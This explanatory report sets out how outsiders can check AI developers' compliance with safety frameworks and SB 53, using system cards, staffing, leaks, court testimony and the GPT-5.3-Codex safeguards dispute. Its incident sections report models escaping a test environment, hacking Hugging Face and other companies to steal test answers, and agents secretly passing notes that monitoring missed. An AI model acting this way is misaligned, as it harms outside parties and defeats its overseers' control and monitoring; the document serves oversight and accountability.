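OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". A stated reason is more useful to outsiders than silence because they can check it. The White House commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so it didn't require a report if GPT-4.1 was weaker than models already on sale. Public benchmarks can help outsiders check whether it was, but they can't show that the model was safe, since a model can be weaker than its rivals overall and still be better at one dangerous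 skill.

That defence would not work in the same form under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. According to AGORA's copy, the law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A model above the threshold needs a report even if better models exist, and a model below it does not, however capable it is. The new test is more precise but harder for outsiders to apply, because they can compare benchmark scores but developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

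### Redactions that the law allows

A developer may leave information out because the law allows it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, as well as material they must withhold to protect public safety or comply with other laws. They have to describe and justify what they removed only as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

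A redaction notice shows that the developer has the information, which removes the doubt in Dye's model about whether there was anything to disclose. Outsiders can also assess the stated reason, and an investigator may be able to check it later against the original, which the developer has to keep. If a card has a gap without a notice, the developer can't rely on this rule to explain it.

However, the rule has a large loophole. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave an awkward result out of a short summary without redacting anything or drawing attention to the gap. An outsider could argue that a summary without the main result is inadequate, but would have no redaction to point to.

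In the Astra card, OpenAI explained several of its omissions. It said its account of safeguards was a public summary of an internal report, which contained details that might help attackers. It withheld the names of software in which Astra had found previously unknown flaws because the makers might not yet have fixed them. It also withheld three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical attacks, but showed them to selected outside experts. These explanations are plausible, but none would justify withholding a risk tier, because a number from 1 to 3 would not help anyone carry out an attack.

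### Telling innocent silence from the other kind

An outsider who finds a gap should list the innocent explanations and look for evidence against each one.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The report is not due yet | The deadline has passed |
| The commitment does not cover this model | The developer reported the item for similar models |
| The developer published it elsewhere or under another name | A search finds nothing, and the developer can't say where it is |
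| Publishing it would be dangerous or reveal a trade secret | Rivals publish the same item, or it contains nothing sensitive |
| The developer replaced an outdated test | The old test disappeared without a note or a successor |
| Somebody forgot | The developer leaves the gap after learning of it |

The easiest check is to ask the developer. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project had to ask Google twice about Gemini 3 Deep Think before the company said it had run additional evaluations. The second answer committed Google to a specific claim that later evidence could contradict, though it didn't prove that Google had run them. SB 53 bans false statements about compliance, so a precise answer also carries some legal risk if it is untrue.

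A company can answer "Did you comply?" with a general statement of confidence. A specific question is harder to evade, such as "Did you assign Astra a loss-of-control tier before 3 September, and in which document?" If the company refuses to answer that too, its refusal is a little more informative than its original silence, because a refusal can't be an oversight. It is still weak evidence, since many companies refuse to discuss anything that might end up in court.

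Earlier system cards help show whether a developer has left out an item or replaced it. Three hacking tests in earlier cards are missing from the Astra card. OpenAI explained that models now did too well on two of them for the results to be informative, and that it had replaced the third with newer automated tests and expert-led assessments. It also reported results for two biology tests one last time before dropping them. Outsiders can use the scores in earlier cards to check whether models had outgrown a test. A gap would deserve much more suspicion if a test disappeared without explanation or replacement just as a model approached the danger level.

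Competitors' model cards show whether publishing a disclosure is practical. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro stated whether the model had reached each critical capability level in the company's framework. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that such conclusions are too sensitive to publish. The comparison does not show that OpenAI had promised to publish them, because a developer is bound by its own framework and the law, not by what its competitors publish.

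Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a missing report is a breach by waiting for its deadline. Before then, its absence is hardly evidence of anything, since careful and careless developers alike may still be writing. After the deadline, its absence may prove a breach without any argument about motives. Waiting would not help with Astra, because both SB 53 and OpenAI's own framework call for publication when a model launches. The remaining dispute is over whether what OpenAI published on launch day was enough.

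## Reading staff changes and job advertisements

When a developer won't say whether it carried out a step in its framework, an outsider can try to find out whether it employed anyone to do it. Companies assign some of the duties in these frameworks to particular officers or committees. If one of those posts was vacant when the company released a model, the company may have skipped the work or had someone else do it without telling the public.

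The outsider first lists the roles named in the version of the framework that applied at the time, along with each role's duty. The duty matters more than the title, as these roles at Anthropic and OpenAI show.

| Role or body | Duty | Effect of a vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*) | Approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, and handles reports of possible breaches | Anthropic breaks its promise to maintain the post |
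| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*) | Reviews the evidence for each covered release and recommends what to do | Nobody carries out the promised review |
| "Safety organization leader" (*Preparedness Framework*) | Oversees the framework together with the Safety Advisory Group | The group oversees the framework alone |
| Head of Preparedness (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*) | May propose changes to that framework | Very little, because six other officers or bodies may propose them too |

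The next step is to find out from company announcements, employees' posts and reports of internal memos who held each role and when, and to compare those dates with release dates. This isn't always possible. For example, OpenAI appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms but does not promise to publish their names, so outsiders would not notice if the group had no members.

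If a post was vacant during a release, the outsider should ask the company who did the job in the meantime. OpenAI's framework requires staff to compile test results into a Capabilities Report before each covered release, so the outsider could ask who submitted and who reviewed the report for that model. A company that had someone covering the post can easily answer.

### Superalignment's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In a statement for that November's AI Safety Summit in the UK, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and said it planned to dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we had secured by June 2023" to the work.

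Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. Four days later Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and had instead drawn on the company's regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz added that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly turned down the team's requests for chips repeatedly, and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI might have dissolved the team because it was moving the work elsewhere, but that does not explain the shortfall in computing power.

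The promise included a number but was still hard to check. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave examples of what the figure could have meant.

| Possible meaning | Share due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% each year for four years | 20% |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% |
| A little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1–2% |

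According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received only 1–2%. That would have fallen short on the first two readings but not on the third. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, so the team never reached its fourth year. OpenAI could still have given the rest to similar research elsewhere in the company, but to check this, outsiders would need to know how much computing power all of that research received.

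Outsiders also need to know what total any reported percentage is based on. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. If its computing power had since tripled, that amount would have been less than 7% of the new total.

The shortfall is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not provide resources it had publicly promised for safety research. It is not evidence that OpenAI breached its framework, because the promise was separate and came five months before the first *Preparedness Framework*.

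### The search for a head of preparedness

That first version (OpenAI, 2023) set up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described the team's job as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks". Version 2 of the framework, published that April, kept the advisory group but did not mention the team or its head. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog noted this omission.

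In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the hire would lead the technical strategy and execution of the *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) put the salary at about $550,000. In February 2026 OpenAI filled the post with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was working on "extremely powerful models" and that strong safety measures were essential.

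Version 2 of OpenAI's framework gave the head of preparedness no duties. It made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing the evidence and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, responsible for the final decision. The vacancy that winter therefore does not show that OpenAI had nobody to carry out the framework, even though the company described the job as leading that work. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had recently disclosed a "high" cybersecurity rating for a new coding model, so somebody was probably applying the framework's thresholds before Scandinaro arrived.

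The advertisement also doesn't reliably show how long the post was empty. A company may advertise months after someone leaves, or while they are still in the job, and it may advertise a new post when all the existing ones are filled. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had become its Responsible Scaling Officer and that the company was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. Someone who saw only that advertisement might have wrongly concluded that nobody was in charge of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

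Conversely, the lack of an advertisement doesn't show that a post is filled. Companies often appoint someone internally, sometimes on an interim basis, as OpenAI did the following summer.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relayed a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, a newly created role, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

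At the end of July, OpenAI made a change that the *Financial Times* described as disbanding the Preparedness team. According to Constantin, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly called this streamlining ahead of selling its shares to the public. OpenAI denied the report and said its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin added the denial to the article the next day and admitted that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment before publication.

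OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether to call the team "disbanded", but they described much the same arrangement. The word matters little for judging whether OpenAI followed its framework, because OpenAI had stopped promising a Preparedness team in April 2025. It would have mattered a great deal under the first version of the framework, which promised one.

Version 2 does mention a "safety organization leader", and that role stayed filled throughout if Jain or Glaese took it over from Heidecke. The framework does not require the leader to be independent of the research department. It is reasonable to worry that research leaders want to release models quickly and may not listen to safety staff who report to them, but this is a criticism of the framework's adequacy.

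Constantin raised a different concern, that no single team now had a full view of the risks. On paper the Safety Advisory Group does, since it reviews the evidence on every category of risk for each covered release. Outsiders can't tell how well it does this, and couldn't before the reorganisation either.

The reorganisation came about five weeks before OpenAI released Astra. The expert-led assessments in Astra's system card suggest that people at the company were still testing for severe risks that summer, although they may have done much of the work before the end of July. If the card had left out a whole category of tests that earlier cards included, the loss of a team responsible for them would have been a plausible explanation.

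In May, OpenAI listed its head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company's August statement named Jain but no head of preparedness. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) recorded an edit to the framework's web page on 4 September but no change of substance, though it tracked the page, not the document itself. An outsider could reasonably ask OpenAI who held the post after July. Even if nobody did, OpenAI would not have broken its framework, because others could still propose changes.

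### How much a departure should change the verdict

A resignation is usually a straw in the wind, and how weak it is depends on how many people the outsider is watching. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of safety staff leave in an ordinary year. If they leave independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaves in a given month is:

- P = 1 − 0.85^(*n* ÷ 12)

The chance P that somebody would resign within a given month without a breach limits how strongly a departure can indicate a breach. Even if every breach made somebody resign within a month, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1 ÷ P.

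| People watched | Chance that at least one leaves in an ordinary month | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35% | 74 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 74.2% | 1.35 |

An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance of a breach and then learns that one of 100 safety staff left in the month after a release can therefore raise that chance to 25% at most. The true effect is much smaller. If a breach had a 5% chance of causing someone to leave, the ratio for the group of 100 would be about 1.02, which is almost no evidence.

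For one officer, the same 5% would give a ratio of about 4.7, which would raise a 20% chance to about 54%. But this calculation holds only if the outsider chose that officer in advance because of the officer's duties under the framework. Someone who waits for any departure and then explains why that person was important is really watching all 100.

Several departures at once often have a common cause, so they may look more serious than they are. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Colleagues may follow one another out because they share a complaint or want to keep working together, so an outsider should not multiply eight likelihood ratios as if the departures were independent.

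Leike's stated reason for leaving is more useful than the number of people who left. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is direct testimony from someone who had run a safety team. It supports the reports that OpenAI gave safety research too few resources, but it doesn't show that the company broke a specific commitment.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Neither company's framework promises to keep a particular researcher or report writer, so neither departure is itself a breach. But Robinson's departure gives outsiders a reason to check whether OpenAI's later system cards are late or leave out tests that earlier ones reported.

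In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", and the researchers claimed that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). If the researchers are right about this effect, outsiders should be less reassured when the remaining staff report no problems, although the firings are not evidence that OpenAI skipped a test.

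Counting safety staff has similar limits. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. A smaller team might therefore run more tests than a larger one did two years earlier. Even a large team might also spend most of its time on matters the framework doesn't cover.

### When the framework promises the post

An empty post is strong evidence that a company is not following its framework when the company promised there to keep the post filled. According to GovAI, Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to "maintain the position" and describes the officer as a designated member of staff. If Anthropic left the post empty for several months, it would break that promise even if every model it released was safe and fully tested. Anthropic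 could fairly call a gap of a few days between officers trivial, and naming an acting officer would probably satisfy the policy.

A long vacancy would also cast doubt on other commitments. The officer has to approve relevant decisions to develop or release models, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy. If Anthropic released a major model or published a new version of the policy while it had no officer, an outsider would have good reason to ask who had approved the release or proposed the change.

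A reorganisation can also break a company's commitment about who reports to whom. Anthropic commits to letting staff raise possible breaches with more than one person, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If it made all of those people report to the officer, it would breach its policy even if no one left. Outsiders would need an organisation chart to notice, but any Anthropic employee could check.

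Promised resources are harder to judge than promised staff positions. Anthropic promises "sufficient" resources, and OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing its framework "where necessary", but neither gives an amount. To let outsiders check such a promise, a company would have to publish what share of what total it will spend, over what period and on what kinds of work, and then report what it spent.

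## Judging leaks and press reports

The public learned from Fortune's sources that OpenAI's Superalignment team had gone short of computing power. Reporters can also find out how much time testers had, who objected to a release and whether anyone skipped a review. Companies sometimes answer reporters' direct questions, as Google did about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Readers can rarely see the evidence behind a leak or press report. But they can ask what kind of sources it relies on, whether those sources were in a position to know, how many are independent, and whether a document supports them. They should also check whether the alleged act broke a written commitment or only departed from good practice, and whether the company denied the facts or only disputed the interpretation.

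| Kind of source | What it can establish | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | What somebody wrote at the time | Whoever leaked it chose what to leave out |
| Court exhibit or testimony | What somebody wrote, or was willing to swear to | Each side's lawyers pick the evidence that helps them |
| Anonymous account | What an insider saw or heard | Readers can't check the person's job or motives |
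| On-the-record reply | The company's position, in words others can quote back to it | The spokesperson may be mistaken, or may answer a different question |
| Incident disclosure by the company | Embarrassing facts that the company admits | The company decides how much to disclose and when |

### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. Three anonymous people told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers did the tests in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

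A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners". The two sides therefore disagreed only about whether a week was enough.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the representative, OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. OpenAI would then have had something to launch in May whatever the results, but outsiders have only the representative's word for this plan.

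Rushing a test did not in itself break OpenAI's framework at the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) summarises the rule for release, which required a model's risk to be "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The rule did not cover how long testing took. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after it released the model, so when the Post's article appeared the public had no official account of the tests to compare it with.

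### Months cut to days

Held also told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for testing in future. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test models, according to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). The Decoder recounted that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and now had days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some had less than a week, and that a current tester called this reckless.

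Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind. A tester knows how much time they had for their own tests, but may not know about the rest of the company's testing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

Many other outlets repeated the story without adding sources, so their coverage still rests on one investigation and eight people. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) presents the cut as fact in its headline but uses the word "reportedly" in the text. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* later listed the cut among OpenAI's actions, citing the newspaper.

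METR's public complaint about having only three weeks to test o3 is better corroboration, because METR put its name to it and was describing its own work. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* notes that METR spent less time on o3 than on the earlier o1. This supports the claim that testing had become shorter, but three weeks is much longer than "days". The complaint may not be fully independent of the newspaper's report either, since the newspaper's eight sources could have included people from outside groups such as METR.

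When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated *Preparedness Framework*. The framework lists what OpenAI promises to do, so it can't show how long anyone had to test o3. It does include an innocent explanation for shorter testing, since OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests, which could take less time.

An allegation about fine-tuning concerned something closer to a written commitment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised to run specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, on models given extra training. But OpenAI had revised its framework by 16 April, the day it released o3. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune (2025)). Anyone alleging that OpenAI broke its promise over o3 would first have to show that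 the old version still applied.

### A denial that turned out to be wrong

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, alleged in the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release, and Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test.

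This allegation looked weak. Kokotajlo gave his name, but his information was second-hand and he produced no document. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed.

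Microsoft then reversed itself. Shaw said in a second statement, included in the updated article (Roose, 2024), that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did use results from an early version of GPT-4 in a small test. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Shaw may have been honestly mistaken the first time, since a spokesperson relies on what colleagues say and may know less than the source. A denial should lower an outsider's confidence less if companies often deny true allegations. Suppose the outsider is 70% sure of an allegation, and companies deny 90% of false allegations. If they also deny 40% of true ones, a denial lowers the outsider's confidence to about 51%. If they deny only 10% of true ones, it falls to about 21%.

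The copy of the article on the NZ Herald's website still has the original denial and no correction. An outsider relying on it would be wrong about the one point both sides now accept. Checking the latest version at the outlet that did the reporting can prevent this mistake.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, the investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it only informally. Microsoft's admission doesn't cover either claim, so an outsider should record both as reported and the missing review as confirmed.

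The test broke an internal rule but not a safety framework, because OpenAI did not have one until December 2023. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in court that the model had not posed a huge risk (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She worried about the precedent, because she wanted the company to follow its processes reliably before the technology became more powerful.

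### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Campbell was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in late April 2026. The most relevant testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, formerly the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board.

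Murati took part in both conversations, so her testimony is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI gave her wrong information about a safety review. It is also evidence that the review took place.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was only assuming that Molo would prove the facts, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. Peters does not name the model Murati was discussing. McCauley told a similar story about the legal department and did name GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkari Forms. If Murati meant the same model, her testimony contradicts Molo's claim that OpenAI skipped the review.

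At the trial, a lawyer also read out part of a 52-page memo in which Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo proves that Sutskever made the accusation to the board, but not that it was true. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), The New Yorker had also drawn on memos compiled by Sutskever. If the magazine and the court used the same memo, an outsider should count it once.

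Musk owns a rival company, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he had sued mainly to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). His motive affects which evidence his lawyers looked for more than it affects whether Murati told the truth. OpenAI's lawyers could also question witnesses, and they got Campbell to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

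The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not establish what Altman told Murati. Even if he did mislead her, the release of GPT-4 Turbo could not have breached the *Preparedness Framework*, because the model came out in November 2023, a month before the framework's first version.

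### When the company discloses the incident itself

A company's own account of an incident is usually the strongest evidence of what happened, because the company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI itself disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they stole the answers to the test they were taking.

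Several experts quickly concluded that the models had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) asked OpenAI whether the models had reached it. The company did not answer that question but promised a technical report.

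Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he noted that the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI had admitted the facts, and the remaining dispute was over how its framework applied to them. OpenAI later rated Astra as Critical, but that does not by itself settle the dispute, because the rating covered only Astra.

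Disclosures can also be incomplete. It later emerged that OpenAI's models had breached a second company and that its agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, whereas Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model responsible. Both accounts could be true if they describe different models or different stages of the attack, so an outsider should check OpenAI's technical report before relying on either.

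A developer that admits its safeguards were off has not necessarily broken its framework. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the hacking test. Its framework calls for testing models that hardly ever refuse, so switching off refusals could be what it had promised to do. The same reason wouldn't justify switching off monitoring, because monitoring doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do.

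Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. It said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outsider would need to find a commitment in Anthropic's framework to monitor models during such tests before calling the missing monitoring a breach.

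### Denying the fact or the interpretation

On 10 February 2026 Fortune reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. Fortune revised the article the same day. The new headline, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), leads with the company's denial. According to a note at the end, Fortune also moved OpenAI's statement higher and clarified what the company meant by a passage in its safety report.

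The revision made the article fairer without withdrawing the allegation. The many people who read only the headline and the first few lines would now learn that OpenAI disputed the claim. The note also lets anyone who cited the earlier version see what changed. Constantin's article about the preparedness team needed a similar revision.

OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the disputed safeguards for this model, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It did not say that it had put the safeguards in place, so outsiders could stop looking for proof that they were missing and concentrate on what the framework meant.

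Fortune also asked the California Attorney General's office, which said it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office gives this answer whether or not it is investigating, outsiders can't use it to tell whether an investigation exists.

### Why so many leaks are about OpenAI

Most of the cases above concern OpenAI. That could be because it behaves worse than other developers, or because its staff talk more or more reporters cover it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter calling for whistleblower protection. The group included nine current and former OpenAI employees, but only two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI executives later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which was not about xAI's safety practices.

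Staff may also keep quiet because speaking out could cost them money. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop such terms.

The chance that a breach leaks depends on how many people know about it and how likely each of them is to talk. If *n* people know, and each has a chance *p* of telling a reporter, then:

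- chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses invented figures and starts from a 20% chance of a breach. It assumes that people decide independently and that nobody leaks a false story.

| People who know | Chance that each one talks | Chance that a breach leaks | Chance of a breach if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 87% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 17% |

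An absence of leaks is reassuring only if many people at the company know how the tests went and feel free to talk. Otherwise, an outsider who hears nothing should stay almost as suspicious as before. Counting leaks is therefore a poor way to compare companies. It can also mislead about a single company over time. For example, OpenAI's promise to release former employees from their agreements left more of them free to speak, whether or not its conduct had changed.

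## Reaching a verdict: the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, along with its system card. By 10 February the Midas Project had accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required. Outsiders can check most of this allegation because nearly all the evidence is in OpenAI's published framework and system card. People still disagree because they interpret one row of a table differently.

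The early steps are simple here. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, was in force on release day, and OpenAI had not yet published its separate governance framework. The system card was published on time, so the remaining step is to compare it with Version 2.

### One row of a table

OpenAI's framework sets out the threshold, the risk and a list of "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" for each level of dangerous ability. If a model is High in cybersecurity, the list calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developer while employees are using it, for instance by getting around the company's monitoring.

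OpenAI's defence relies on the column that describes the risk, which lists two. The first is that attackers could automate and scale up their work. The second is that a model could get past OpenAI's own restrictions, and the sentence describing this second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a human directing it.

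OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. In a note on internal use, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. Readers might think it required the misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI said it had meant only those that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

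### What the words mean

The Midas Project reads the list of safeguards as written, with no condition about autonomy. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Fortune later revised Nolan's article to lead with OpenAI's denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

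These critics all read the same words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four witnesses to an event. They were also not fully independent, since Mowshowitz cites both the Midas Project and Adler. Zach Stein-Perlman's April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more useful because he wrote it before there was a disputed model to attack or defend. It describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. But this was a remark in brackets, and Stein-Perlman may have left out a condition to keep it short.

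Two details of the framework support the critics. The list of safeguards already includes conditions such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. Also, an appendix on misalignment safeguards lists several claims that can show a model is safe enough, and one is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Listing that claim would have little point if a model without autonomy never needed the safeguards. On this reading, autonomy matters, but OpenAI has to show in a written report that the model lacks it.

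OpenAI can also argue from its framework, which tells staff to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could arise. The misalignment risk in this row depends on autonomy, so safeguards against it would have little purpose for a model that isn't autonomous. The heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines", although this item begins with "Require".

A second table in the framework covers abilities that OpenAI is still studying. For long-range autonomy, it lists a possible requirement that any model rated High in a tracked category have a misalignment safeguards report. If this applies only to models with long-range autonomy, it fits OpenAI's account. Taken literally, it would cover every High model, including those OpenAI had rated High for biology since 2025, and would make the company's position worse.

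The text favors the critics. OpenAI's reading fits the row's purpose, but it moves a condition from one column into another that already has different conditions. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because the company published this interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI could have done so, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks.

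GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, so there was no past practice that might have shown what the company meant by the rule.

### Separating facts from meanings

The allegation combines several claims, and only some of them are about what happened.

| Claim | Fact or meaning? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity | Fact | Both sides agree |
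| A High rating given as a precaution triggers the same duties as a certain one | Meaning | OpenAI did not dispute it, and wrote that the rating activated "the associated safeguards" |
| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | Fact, but "large-scale" has no definition | Probably true, since OpenAI describes a large monitoring system for its internal use of Codex |
| OpenAI lacked misalignment safeguards of the required standard | Fact | Probably true |
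| A High rating in cybersecurity is enough to require them | Meaning | Disputed |
| The model had long-range autonomy | Fact | Disputed, and OpenAI had no robust test for it |
| OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy | Meaning | Disputed |

The safeguards can only be called "probably" missing, because OpenAI never said outright that it lacked them. Its framework allows several ways to meet the standard, and the system card contains some relevant evidence. For example, the model runs by default in a sealed environment without network access. OpenAI also monitored employees' use of the model and saw signs that it was unlikely to misbehave.

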